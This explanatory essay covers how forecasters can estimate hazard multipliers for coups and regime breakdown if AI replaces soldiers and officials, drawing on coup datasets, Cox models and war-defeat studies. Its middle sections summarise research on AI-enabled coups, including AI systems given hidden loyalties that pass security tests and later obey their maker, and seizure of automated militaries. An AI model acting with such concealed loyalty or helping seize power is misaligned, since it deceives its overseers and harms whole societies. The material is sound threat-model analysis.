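# Hazard multipliers for coups and regime breakdown when AI replaces human cooperation

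## Coup rates, hazards and multipliers

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the government's leader. Political scientists have compiled lists of coups since the end of the Second World War, which can be used to calculate the number of coups per state per year. To estimate the rate in the age of artificial intelligence (AI), some forecasters take such a historical rate and apply a multiplier for AI's effect. How large a multiplier they can defend, and whether it should exceed one at all, depends first on which event the rate counts.

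Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a coup attempt in some country at 4% a year, and the government plans to replace most of the troops around the capital with autonomous weapons. She must decide whether to keep her estimate, multiply it by 5 or 20, or halve it. Seizing or keeping power has always required soldiers, police and officials, any of whom could refuse. Machines that could do their work would remove that check on both plotters and sitting rulers.

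### Hazard, baseline and multiplier

The hazard of an event is its yearly rate among the states or rulers that have not yet had it. If 100 states enter a year and four have a coup attempt, the hazard is about 0.04 per year, or 4%. A regime that has fallen cannot fall again, so it drops out of the count. Coup attempts can recur, so an analyst starts timing again after each one.

The baseline hazard is the hazard without the factor in question. The multiplier, called the hazard ratio in statistics, is the hazard with the factor divided by the baseline hazard. A multiplier above one means the factor raises the risk, and a multiplier below one means it lowers the risk.

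Many published hazard ratios come from a model that the British statistician David Cox introduced in 1972:

h(t) = h0(t) × exp(bx)

Here h(t) is the hazard at time t, and h0(t) is the baseline hazard at t. The variable x represents the factor and, in the simplest case, equals 0 when the factor is absent and 1 when it is present. The researcher estimates b from data. When x is 0, exp(bx) equals 1, so the hazard equals the baseline. When x is 1, the hazard is the baseline times exp(b), so exp(b) is the multiplier. A b of 1.61 gives a multiplier of 5, a b of 3.00 gives a multiplier of 20, and a b of −0.69 halves the hazard.

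When the model has several factors, their exponents add, so their multipliers multiply. For example, multipliers of 3 and 2 together give 6. If defeated armies also tend to go unpaid, a forecaster who multiplies one study's multiplier for defeat in war by another study's multiplier for an unpaid army counts some of the same risk twice.

Cox's method estimates b without any knowledge of h0(t). Each time a regime falls, the researcher takes all the regimes that were standing just before and calculates how likely it was that this one would fall rather than another. They all share the same h0(t), so it cancels out. Suppose ten regimes are standing and two of them have the factor. If the multiplier is 1, there is a 20% chance that the next regime to fall is one of those two. If the multiplier is 5, the chance is (2 × 5) / (2 × 5 + 8), or 56%. The estimate of b is the value that makes the observed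 sequence of falls most probable. The method therefore needs cases that have the factor, and no state has yet replaced its army with machines. Researchers can't estimate a multiplier for AI this way, so they have to rely on theory and on analogy with factors they have been able to measure.

The model also assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the factor multiplies the hazard by the same number at every moment and for every case. A multiplier of 5 would raise the annual hazard from 0.1% to 0.5% in a stable democracy, and from 4% to 20% in a fragile military government. The proportionality assumption often fails in real data.

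Some of the best-known work on coups reports effects in percentage points rather than as multipliers. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) tested 66 proposed causes of coups on monthly data from 164 countries, running more than three million regressions. It used linear probability models, in which a factor adds a fixed number of percentage points to the risk. Converting such a result into a multiplier requires a baseline risk, and the multiplier can vary greatly with the baseline chosen. For example, an LSE student project, *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, associated a coup in the past five years with about 10 percentage points of extra predicted risk. Adding 10 points gives a multiplier of 3.5 if the baseline is 4%, but 101 if it is 0.1%.

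### Which event the rate counts

Most quantitative research on coups uses a dataset by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. Their paper *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt move by soldiers or other elites "within the state apparatus" to oust a country's chief executive. "Overt" excludes plots and rumors, which are hard to verify and which governments sometimes invent to justify repression. In October 2000, for example, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, but nobody had moved to take power. "Within the state apparatus" excludes foreign armies, such as the Tanzanian force that drove out Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979. Coups with foreign help still count. The Iranian coup of 1953 is included because Iranians carried it out, although it would have been unlikely without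 the CIA.

The definition covers coup attempts by civilians as well as officers. Powell and Thyne wanted to include attempts that civilians begin but whose outcome the army decides, since a list of purely military coups would overrepresent successes. Their example is Senegal in 1962, where Prime Minister Mamadou Dia's attempt failed because he could not win support throughout the military, a kind of failure that machine soldiers might prevent.

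An attempt is a *successful coup* if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 therefore failed. Powell and Thyne concede that the seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it is easy to check, unlike most plotters' real aims.

Attempts and successes need separate multipliers, because the hazard of a successful coup is the hazard of an attempt times the chance that an attempt succeeds. About half of all attempts have succeeded, so a technology that made every attempt succeed would only roughly double the rate of successful coups. Any multiplier above about 2 for successful coups has to come at least partly from more attempts.

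In a *self-coup*, a leader already in office illegally extends their power, for instance by shutting down the legislature or annulling the constitution. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such cases from their list because the push came from the executive. Wikipedia's *Coup d'état* gives an estimate of 148 self-coup attempts from 1946 to the beginning of 2021, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. That is a little over 1% of country-years (a country-year is one state observed for one year). The standard coup rate excludes self-coups, so it does not measure the risk that an elected president will use automated police to cancel an election.

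*Regime breakdown* is a broader term than either, meaning the end of a set of rulers and rules by any route, including coup, uprising, election or invasion. Amin's regime broke down without a coup, as did that of Syngman Rhee in South Korea, who resigned in 1960 after mass student protests. A coup can also leave the regime in place, as when a palace coup replaces one faction of the ruling group with another.

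The effect of AI may also depend on the type of regime. A democracy can break down through a coup or a self-coup by its elected leader, while an autocracy can give way to a democracy or to another autocracy. If AI lets rulers do without reluctant soldiers, it could plausibly raise the breakdown rate for democracies and lower it for autocracies. A single multiplier for "regime breakdown" would then average two opposite effects.

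Some recent events are still hard to classify. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to Niger's military government across the capital, Niamey, for several hours before the defense ministry said it was back in control. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou treats this as an apparent coup attempt and points to the alleged role of junior officers and frontline troops. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) describes it as a mutiny by young soldiers. Powell and Thyne's rules distinguish the two by whether the soldiers meant to unseat the ruler. For example, they class a Nepalese police revolt over poor food rations as a mutiny because nobody challenged the prime minister.

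### What the counts come to

Powell and Thyne built their list by merging 14 earlier datasets and checking the entries against news archives. Of 1,259 alleged coups that needed checking, almost two-thirds did not meet their definition or could not be matched to a documented event. The final list has 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed. They took place in 94 states, with 169 attempts in Africa and 12 in Europe.

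The dataset had recorded 491 coup attempts by the end of 2023. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on irregular changes of power, reports 245 successful coups in the same dataset through 2024. There have been somewhat more than 12,000 country-years since 1950, which gives roughly 4 attempts and 2 successful coups per 100 country-years.

Several attempts have followed. allAfrica reported in December 2025 that soldiers had ousted the presidents of Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and failed to oust Benin's, all within about two months. Powell and Thyne provisionally added the Niger attempt on the day it happened. These four attempts bring the total to at least 495 by the end of August 2026. This is an unofficial tally, and Powell and Thyne have said that larger updates will bring substantial revisions.

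Coup attempts have become much rarer than the long-run average suggests. The first 61 years of the data contain about 7.5 attempts a year. The next 13 years add only 34, or 2.6 a year, assuming the earlier entries have stayed the same. Across some 195 states, that is about 1.3% per state per year, a third of the average since 1950. Africa has recently gone against the trend, with 11 successful military takeovers from 2020 to December 2025, according to allAfrica. Counting only those successes, the rate for the continent's 54 states is about 3.4% per state per year.

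Estimated coup rates also depend on the dataset. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. Without the conspiracies, it has 880 events, compared with about 495 in Powell and Thyne's dataset. The extra five years at the start explain little of the gap, so most of it must come from broader inclusion rules.

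Analysts also differ over how to count several attempts in one year. The codebook that Powell and Thyne released with their data in 2011 has room for up to four attempts per country per year. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026), which uses the Cline Center's data, counts coup-years, so a country with three attempts in one year counts once. Wherever attempts cluster, the coup-year rate is lower than the event rate, because it measures the chance of at least one attempt in a year rather than the expected number of attempts.

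The breakdown of autocracies needs a separate rate from the 4% for coup attempts. The coup rate covers all states, including democracies, and about half of the attempts it counts failed. The breakdown rate is the number of autocracies that ended, by any route, divided by the total number of years autocracies were in power. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020), which examines whether foreign sponsorship helped dictatorships survive between 1946 and 2010, covers regime breakdown in general, not just coups.

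These averages don't describe rich, long-established democracies. According to the LSE project, more than 90% of coups have occurred under governments that were not democratic. Bolivia had 23 attempts between 1950 and 1984, while South Africa has had none since 1950. A forecaster might use a rate of 0.1% a year for the safest states, but this is a round number, not a measurement. If an event has never happened in n country-years, we can be 95% confident only that its annual rate is below about 3/n. Thirty democracies that each went 75 years without an attempt would give 2,250 country-years and an upper bound of 0.13% a year, though the true rate could be a tenth of that.

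### From a multiplier to a probability

Readers of forecasts usually want a probability over some period, such as the chance of at least one coup attempt in ten years. If the hazard stays constant, the conversion is

P = 1 − exp(−M × h × T)

where h is the baseline hazard per year, M the multiplier and T the number of years. The formula follows from the definition of a hazard. In any short stretch of time a state escapes the event with a probability slightly below one, and to get through the whole period it must escape in every stretch. Multiplying all those probabilities together gives exp(−M × h × T), the chance of no event, and P is the remainder.

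Over ten years the two baselines above, 0.1% for a very stable state and 4% for the average of all states since 1950, give these results:

| Baseline hazard | Multiplier of 1 | Multiplier of 5 | Multiplier of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 4% a year | 33% | 86% | nearly 100% |

In the stable state, the ten-year probability rises almost in proportion to the multiplier. In the average state it rises much less, because it starts at 33% and cannot exceed 100%. A multiplier of 5 raises it by a factor of only 2.6, and a multiplier of 20 by a factor of 3. The multiplier has to be applied to the hazard rather than the probability, because multiplying 33% by 5 would give 165%.

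The hazard of 80% a year in the table's last cell also looks suspect. At that rate, the typical country would see its first coup attempt within about fifteen months. Bolivia averaged two attempts every three years in its worst postwar decades, so a multiplier of 20 on the world average would make the ordinary state more coup-prone than Bolivia was then. Anyone who finds that absurd has reason to reject the multiplier or restrict it to states with much lower baselines.

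The ten-year probability depends on when machines replace the troops, because the exponent is the sum of the yearly hazards. If the replacement happens halfway through the decade and the multiplier is 5, the average state spends five years at 4% and five at 20%. The exponent is then 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2, and the ten-year probability is 70%, compared with 86% if machines replace the troops at the start.

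Solving the formula for the multiplier gives M = −ln(1 − P) / (h × T), which is often the best way to examine a forecast that doesn't state one. A 10% chance of a coup attempt in a very stable democracy over the next ten years, against a baseline of 0.1% a year, implies a multiplier of about 10.5. A 50% chance for the average state implies a multiplier of 1.7. The first forecast therefore implies a far larger effect from AI, even though its probability is lower.

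## What theory predicts when rulers need fewer people

A forecaster who multiplies the hazard of a coup by ten because of AI needs a reason for the increase. The usual argument is that seizing or keeping power takes many people, and because any of them might refuse, some attempts fail and others never start. AI could do these people's work and obey a single person, so, on this argument, the hazard must change. Each premise has its own support and weak points, and the conclusion doesn't establish how much the hazard changes or whether it rises or falls.

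### Why rulers and plotters need other people

The first two premises are much older than AI. Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who studied nonviolent resistance, built a theory of power on them. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp 1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, people who obey and help, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favor obedience, material resources, and the means to punish. All six depend on cooperation. Even punishment requires willing police and soldiers. In Sharp's view, the harm that disobedience does to a ruler grows with the number of people and institutions that disobey and with how much the ruler depends on them. AI would reduce that dependence, so a strike by a million clerks would do a ruler little harm if software already did their work.

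Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003, gives a narrower account of whose cooperation counts. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the ruler needs. Rulers keep that support by giving rewards. A supporter who defects to a challenger may not get a place in the challenger's coalition. If the challenger needs 100 people out of a selectorate of 10,000 and picks them at random, the defector has a 1% chance of being included.

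Suppose AI cuts the number needed to 10 but leaves the selectorate at 10,000. A defector's chance of a place in the next regime falls to 0.1%, so supporters have even more reason to stay loyal. But automation might shrink the selectorate too, for instance if only 20 people hold the credentials for the army's systems. A defector's chance would then be 50%, so needing fewer people does not necessarily make a ruler safer.

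Coup plotters can succeed with very few active helpers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, notes that 60 troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But plotters need large numbers of people to stand aside. According to Sharp and Jenkins in *The Anti-Coup*, a coup can succeed only if those who take no part support it, stay passive or lack the means to stop it.

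In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), a podcast interview, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a minority of soldiers could beat the majority. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they try to join whichever side is going to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals back them, or they call the top officers to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army can win this way even if most of the rest opposes it, as long as the opponents don't know how numerous they are.

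People sometimes refuse to cooperate with a coup. The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace (2010) gives three frequently cited cases: Germany in 1920, Algeria and France in 1961, and the Soviet Union in 1991. In Germany, troops drove out the elected government and installed Wolfgang Kapp. He faced a general strike and uncooperative officials, and gave up within days. In 1961, French officers seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from negotiating Algerian independence, and ten million workers in France joined a one-hour strike against them. People can also refuse long after a coup. Davidson told Filan of a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with its rule.

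Deterrence is harder to document because datasets don't record coups that nobody attempted. Sharp and Jenkins argue that would-be plotters hold back when they expect resistance from civil servants, police and parts of the army. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

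Sharp's theory may exaggerate how freely people can refuse. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, objected that it treats consent as an individual choice and neglects the structures that keep people obedient. In a bureaucracy, almost everyone has superiors and subordinates, and the routines are hard to escape. Workers who might strike are often divided by pay, status and ethnicity, and some owe their positions to the regime. If Martin is right, human refusal is a weaker check than Sharp believed, so AI would raise the hazard less by removing it. Martin also pointed out that technology already affects how well people can resist. Telephones, for example, help people organize against a ruler more than television does.

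### What AI would change

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. They describe three ways it could help someone take power. Leaders could replace their staff with systems that obey only them. Developers could build in a hidden loyalty, so that a system passes its security tests and later follows its maker's orders. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to outmaneuver everyone else. The last route would work even if no army or ministry had adopted AI.

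In one of their scenarios, a military in an arms race buys robots in a hurry and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. Davidson told Filan that current US law might permit robots that simply follow the president as commander in chief. But American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law, so a president attempting a self-coup could expect little help from them.

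Partial automation would be enough for a coup. Davidson argued that one person could seize power if 10% of a country's military systems secretly obeyed them and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. In the same way, 60 soldiers could depose a president if the rest of the army did not intervene.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a related conclusion without assuming that anyone plots to take power. States have relied on citizens for taxes, labor and military service, which has given governments a reason to keep them reasonably content. Human security forces also constrain a government because they can refuse its orders, overthrow it, or let others overthrow it. AI would weaken these constraints, and automated surveillance could stop protests before they spread. Governments might adopt the systems for ordinary reasons, such as cutting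 costs or keeping up with a rival state. The hazard would then change gradually over many years, so the multiplier would have no single start date.

AI could supply the labor, skills and means of punishment on Sharp's list, but owning the machines does not make people believe that the owner has a right to rule. A ruler would also still need the engineers who keep the systems running.

The most disputable premise is that the systems would obey one person. Davidson and colleagues recommend AI that follows the law and refuses to help with a coup, several independent suppliers of military systems, and a rule that no one person may command enough of those systems to seize power. An army built this way might refuse illegal orders more reliably than human soldiers do, but it would have to let machines decide which orders are illegal. Today's militaries leave that judgment to human operators and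 may not want to hand it over.

### Which events become more likely

The direction of the effect depends on the event and on who controls the systems:

| Event | Effect on the hazard | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' coup against a ruler who controls the machines | Lower | Officers command fewer troops, and the machines will not stand aside |
| Uprising against a ruler who controls the machines | Lower | Nobody in the security forces refuses to fire, and strikes cost the ruler less |
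| Self-coup by a leader who controls the machines | Higher | The leader needs fewer people willing to break the law |
| Coup by an insider or outsider who captures the machines | Higher | The captor gains an army without winning over soldiers |
| Any coup or self-coup, if the machines reject illegal orders from everyone | Lower | Refusal becomes more dependable |
| Breakdown of an autocracy | Lower if the ruler keeps control, higher if capture is easy | Fewer coups and uprisings, set against a new way to fall |
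| Breakdown of a democracy | Probably higher | Self-coups become easier, and ordinary coups were already rare |

When AI replaces human cooperation, self-coups should become more likely and officers' coups less likely. An elected president who wants to shut down the legislature may already have legal command of the machines, while a colonel would have to take them from someone else. Davidson told Filan that AI makes self-coups, which he calls executive coups, a fair bit more plausible. Leaders who attempt one today need a justification that will hold a broad coalition together, and they could be more brazen if they no longer needed that support.

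The main threat to a ruler who has replaced people with AI is that someone else will seize control of the AI systems. That could be a general with the right access credentials, a hacker or the head of an AI project. The standard coup data would miss some of these cases. Powell and Thyne count only attempts by elites within the state apparatus, so they would include a takeover by the director of a government AI program but might not include one by the chief executive of a private company. A forecast that multiplies their baseline rate may therefore leave out takeovers by AI companies.

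Estimating the net effect on regime breakdown requires adding up the opposing effects. Suppose an autocracy has a breakdown hazard of 5% a year: 2% from officers' coups, 1.5% from uprisings and 1.5% from everything else. Automation cuts the first two by 80% but adds a 1% annual risk that someone captures the automated systems. The total becomes 0.4 + 0.3 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 3.2%, a multiplier of 0.64. If the risk of capture is 4% instead, the total is 6.2% and the multiplier is 1.24. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that automation can raise or lower an autocracy's breakdown hazard depending on how well the ruler secures the systems.

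### The plotter's choice

Gassebner and colleagues organize the proposed causes of coups around a simple decision. A plotter acts if

pB + (1 − p)C > Q

where p is the probability of success, B the payoff from success, C the payoff from failure, and Q the value of leaving things as they are. C is normally negative, since failed plotters face exile, prison or execution. Rearranging gives the lowest probability of success at which a plotter will act:

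p > (Q − C) / (B − C)

With B = 100, C = −100 and Q = 20, the threshold is 120/200, or a 60% chance of success. A plotter with a 40% chance using human troops would not act, but one with a 70% chance using captured machines would. If the ruler can triple the penalty for failure, so that C = −300, the threshold rises to 80% and neither plotter would act.

Most of the causes in the literature work through p, which reflects how hard a coup is to organize. A large part of the difficulty is keeping the plot secret. Suppose each accomplice has a 2% chance of giving it away. A plot with 50 accomplices would stay secret with probability 0.98^50, or 36%. If machines replaced 45 of them, that probability would rise to 90%. But if the government's own AI raised the chance of exposure to 10% per accomplice, the smaller plot would stay secret only 59% of the time.

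AI could also change the payoffs. A plotter who needs fewer supporters has fewer people to reward, which raises B. Q falls for officers who are about to lose their jobs. Gassebner and colleagues mention cuts to the military budget as a possible trigger for coups, and a plan to replace the officer corps would be a much deeper cut. By this reasoning, the hazard of an officers' coup could rise before AI replaces the officers and fall afterward.

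Because plotters act only when their chances pass a threshold, the number of attempts need not change in proportion to p. A small improvement in their chances produces many attempts if many potential plotters are just below the threshold, but even a large improvement produces none if they are all far enough below it. The share of attempts that succeed is also a poor measure of how much the odds have improved, because better odds draw in plotters who would not have tried before, so attempts could triple while the success rate stayed near one half.

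### Two bounds on the multiplier

Simple arithmetic limits what the argument can deliver. The two derivations below are illustrations, and the quantities in the second have never been measured.

The first is that a higher success rate alone can only about double the number of successful coups, because half of attempts already succeed. Multiplying successful coups by 10 would therefore take at least five times as many attempts. At the recent rate of 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, that would mean at least 13 a year, well above even the 7.5 a year from 1950 to 2010.

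This limit of 2 assumes that the global success rate applies to the state. In general, the limit is one divided by the old success rate, so it would be 10 in a country where one attempt in ten succeeds. Long-established democracies have had too few attempts for anyone to estimate their success rate.

The second derivation starts from refusal. Suppose that, if nobody ever refused, people would successfully seize power F times a year, and that refusal now blocks a share b of these seizures, either by defeating them or by deterring them. The observed rate is F(1 − b). If AI removes refusal entirely, the rate rises to F, and the multiplier is

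M = F / [F(1 − b)] = 1 / (1 − b)

A multiplier of 10 therefore requires b = 90%, and a multiplier of 100 requires b = 99%. For every seizure that happens today, refusal must be preventing nine others in the first case and 99 in the second. Coup datasets contain about one failed attempt for every success. Even if refusal caused all of those failures, they would account for only one of the nine, and the other eight would be seizures that nobody attempted. A large multiplier depends almost entirely on deterrence, the part of the argument with the least direct evidence.

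AI may remove only part of the refusal. If it unblocks a share d of the blocked seizures, the new rate is F(1 − b) + Fbd, and dividing by the old rate gives

M = 1 + bd / (1 − b)

| Share blocked (b) | d = 25% | d = 50% | d = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.25 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 25.75 | 50.5 | 100 |

When b is 90% and d is 50%, the multiplier is 5.5. Replacing b with bd in the earlier formula, to get M = 1/(1 − bd), wrongly gives 1.8. That version counts the seizures that refusal still blocks as if they took place both before and after the change, which pulls the ratio toward one.

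The value of d depends on whose cooperation a seizure needs, as well as on the share of jobs that machines take over. If soldiers, officials and engineers can each stop a seizure on their own, replacing the soldiers allows only those seizures that soldiers alone were blocking. If instead a small force can win while everyone else waits, automating a tenth of the army might allow most of the blocked seizures.

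The derivation also assumes that F stays the same, so AI neither creates new would-be rulers nor discourages existing ones. It assumes that every unblocked seizure succeeds, so the incumbent has gained no new defenses. If the incumbent's own machines stop a share c of the seizures that would otherwise succeed, the multiplier is multiplied by (1 − c). With b = 90%, full removal of refusal and c = 95%, the multiplier is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the ruler faces half the original hazard even though refusal no longer blocks any seizures.

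### Estimates from a model of coordination

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Matthew Baker, Khaled Eltokhy and Weichao Guo, July 2026) separates three things that most coup studies mix together: how desirable a coup is, how strong the regime is, and how much potential participants know about the regime's strength. In a global game, many people decide at the same time whether to join an action that pays off only if enough others join, and each has slightly different information about how many are needed.

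The model has two stages. In the first, potential participants observe the average benefit of a successful coup, and an attempt takes place if the benefit is positive. In the second, each person receives an imprecise signal of the regime's strength and joins if the regime looks weak enough. A regime with a strength of 0.6 falls if at least 60% join. A regime with a strength of zero or below falls even if nobody joins, and one with a strength above 1 survives even if everyone does.

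This model can easily include machines, although Baker and his coauthors do not discuss them. If a plotter's machines do the work of half the potential participants, a regime of strength 0.6 falls when only 10% of those people join. If the ruler has the machines instead, the regime's strength rises from 0.6 to 1.1, and it survives even if every potential participant joins.

A larger benefit also lets plotters defeat stronger regimes. When information is nearly perfect and the penalty for failure is 1, a coup succeeds if the regime's strength is at most b/(1 + b), where b is the benefit. Plotters can therefore topple regimes with a strength of up to 0.5 when the benefit is 1, and up to 0.8 when it is 4.

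The data contain 839 coup-years between 1950 and 2021, of which 376 saw a successful coup. Attempts with more participation succeeded more often. Of the 82 attempts with broad popular support, 71 succeeded. The data class 198 attempts as conspiracies, which the model treats as having less than 10% participation, and all of them failed. Among the 559 attempts in between, 55% succeeded. The failure of every conspiracy may be partly due to labeling, since a plot that the authorities expose early is likely to be recorded as a conspiracy.

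Baker and his coauthors then asked how history would have differed if one factor had been higher by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the data. They used the 5,076 country-years with complete information, which include 398 coup-years, 173 of them successful.

| Factor raised by one standard deviation | Change in attempts | Change in successful coups |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy score | −7% | −6% |
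| Coup-proofing | None | +15.5% |
| Reliability of information | None | +0.2% |

As multipliers for successful coups, these are 0.94, 1.16 and 1.00. The increase for coup-proofing, which means precautions such as splitting the army into rival units, is surprising. Baker and his coauthors suggest that vulnerable governments are the ones that adopt it, so the precautions would be a symptom of weakness rather than its cause. They present all three results as illustrations of the method.

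The zeros for attempts result from the model's assumption that only the benefit of a coup determines whether plotters attempt one. Under that assumption, a stronger regime can defeat plotters but not deter them. In Gassebner and colleagues' formula, by contrast, a lower chance of success is enough to deter a plotter. The assumption also means that the model can explain the long decline in coup attempts only by falling benefits, although attempts would also have declined if plotters had expected more resistance.

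The model therefore cannot show whether human refusal deters coups. If machines made all 398 attempts in the model succeed, successful coups would rise from 173 to 398, a multiplier of 2.3. A larger multiplier would require more attempts, which in this model can come only from a larger benefit.

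## Military defeat and economic collapse as benchmarks

No state has yet replaced its soldiers with machines, but many have lost wars or gone through deep recessions, and political scientists have measured what happened to their rulers. Forecasters can compare their multipliers for AI with these measurements. A forecaster who multiplies the hazard of a coup by 10 is assuming that AI endangers a ruler about as much as losing a war does in the year of the defeat, and far more than a recession does.

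Defeat is a useful comparison because it changes how willing people are to keep a ruler in office, in ways Goemans (2008) describes in *Which Way Out?*. Officers who fought badly expect the government to reorganize the army and end their careers, and a coup lets them prevent that. They may also want to overturn a peace treaty that limits the army's size. Everyone in the country has also seen the leader fail, so plotters can expect others to join them or at least stand aside. Bolivia's generals deposed President Daniel Salamanca in 1934, while the country was losing the Chaco War to Paraguay, and the army overthrew his successor, José Luis Tejada Sorzano, in 1936, the year after the fighting ended. King Constantine I of Greece lost his throne after a disastrous war with Turkey.

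### Defeat in war

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Randolph Siverson published an early estimate in 1995, based on wars from 1816 to 1975. They used a Weibull model, which assumes that the baseline hazard follows a particular curve:

h0(t) = λ × p × t^(p − 1)

Here t is the leader's time in office. If p is below 1, the risk of losing office falls steadily over time, and if p is above 1, it rises. They found that defeat and heavy losses shortened the tenure of leaders of every kind. In 2004 Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans used a Cox model, which doesn't assume that the risk steadily rises or falls. They found instead that defeat shortened the tenure of leaders in autocracies and in mixed regimes, which combine democratic and autocratic features, but not in democracies. Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), likewise concluded that a democratic leader's tenure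 depends relatively little on how a war ends.

Both earlier studies counted any loss of office, so they treated an election defeat the same as a coup. Goemans's 2008 paper separates the two. He followed 2,130 leaders from 164 countries between 1919 and 2003, with one record per leader per calendar year. He calls a removal regular if it follows the country's rules or conventions, as when a leader loses an election or reaches a term limit. An irregular removal breaks those rules or conventions, as in a coup, revolt, assassination, civil war defeat or foreign invasion. In his data, 1,319 leaders lost office regularly and 477 irregularly.

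Regular and irregular removal are competing risks because a leader who has lost office in an election can no longer fall to a coup. Goemans ran a separate Cox regression for each, treating leaders who left by the other route as having dropped out of observation. He controlled for regime type, income, economic growth, civil war, the leader's age and how the leader came to power. The hazard multiplier is exp(b), with a 95% interval from exp(b − 1.96 × SE) to exp(b + 1.96 × SE), where b is the regression coefficient and SE is its standard error.

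| Type of exit | b for defeat in war (SE) | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.680 (0.255) | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.3 |
| Regular | −0.534 (0.507) | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.6 |
| Irregular | 2.096 (0.340) | 8.1 | 4.2 to 16 |

The same defeat therefore has a multiplier of 2 or 8 depending on which exits the researcher counts. This largely explains why democratic leaders seem to be safe after a defeat. Goemans estimates that a leader of a parliamentary democracy who took office regularly and stays at peace has about an 8% chance of regular removal in the first year and a 1% chance of irregular removal. If defeat multiplies only the irregular risk by 8.1, the combined hazard rises from 9% to about 16%, a multiplier of 1.8. In a mixed regime the two risks are about 2% and 4.5%, so the combined hazard rises from 6.5% to about 39%, a multiplier of 6. An autocrat has almost no risk of regular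 removal in the first year, so the combined multiplier is close to 8.

Chiozza and Goemans, in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), estimated even larger effects from 10,959 yearly records of leaders. They separate regular removal from forcible removal, after which a leader can expect exile, prison or death. Their models allow for unmeasured differences between countries but leave out the economic and personal controls in Goemans's paper, which may explain part of the gap between their multiplier of 18 and his of 8. Converting their coefficients for defeat in war gives the following multipliers, with 95% intervals in brackets:

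| Leaders | Forcible removal | Regular removal |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18 (9.9 to 35) | 0.67 (0.26 to 1.7) |
| Autocracies | 39 (13 to 119) | 11 (1.0 to 116) |
| Mixed regimes | 12 (4.3 to 32) | 0.99 (0.29 to 3.4) |
| Parliamentary democracies | 43 (3.3 to 563) | 0.17 (0.01 to 2.9) |
| Presidential democracies | 17 (1.0 to 274) | 0.16 (0.003 to 8.8) |

Defeat seems to raise the relative risk of forcible removal in democracies too. The absolute risk stays small because the baseline is so low, and the intervals are extremely wide because very few democratic leaders have lost a war and then lost office by force.

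With so few cases, ordinary Cox estimation can break down. For example, no leader in these data who won a war while the economy was growing suffered forcible removal. The coefficient that best fits such data is minus infinity, which would mean that victory makes forcible removal impossible. The same problem can also produce absurdly large numbers. Chiozza and Goemans cite a hazard model from 2004 in which sparse data led to an estimate of about 71,000. Their remedy is to maximize

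ln(L) − ½ × θ × (sum of the squared coefficients)

instead of ln(L) alone, where L is the likelihood of the observed data and θ is a number that the researcher chooses, in their case 10. The second term penalizes extreme coefficients and pulls them toward zero. They applied it to the war outcomes in both kinds of democracy, so the 43 and the 17 in the table depend partly on the choice of penalty.

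A year after losing a war, 25 of 49 leaders were still in power, 12 were in exile and 7 were in jail. Of 100 leaders whose wars had ended in victory or a draw, only three were in exile or jail. Converting 19 in 49 and 3 in 100 to hazards gives a ratio of about 16, close to the 18 from the Cox model. But the second group had only three such cases, and two more would have cut the ratio to under 10.

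Defeat in an international crisis short of full-scale war had a smaller effect. The hazard multiplier is 3.8 (interval 2.1 to 6.9) for forcible removal in the 2011 book and 2.4 (interval 1.3 to 4.5) for irregular removal in Goemans's paper.

### Why the defeat figure overstates a lasting effect

A multiplier of 8 or 18 applies only to the period just after the defeat. Goemans assumed that the effect fades. He divided the defeat variable by the number of years since the war, so it equals 1 in the first year, 1/2 in the second and 1/3 in the third. The multiplier in year n is therefore exp(2.096 / n).

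| Year after defeat | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 8.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

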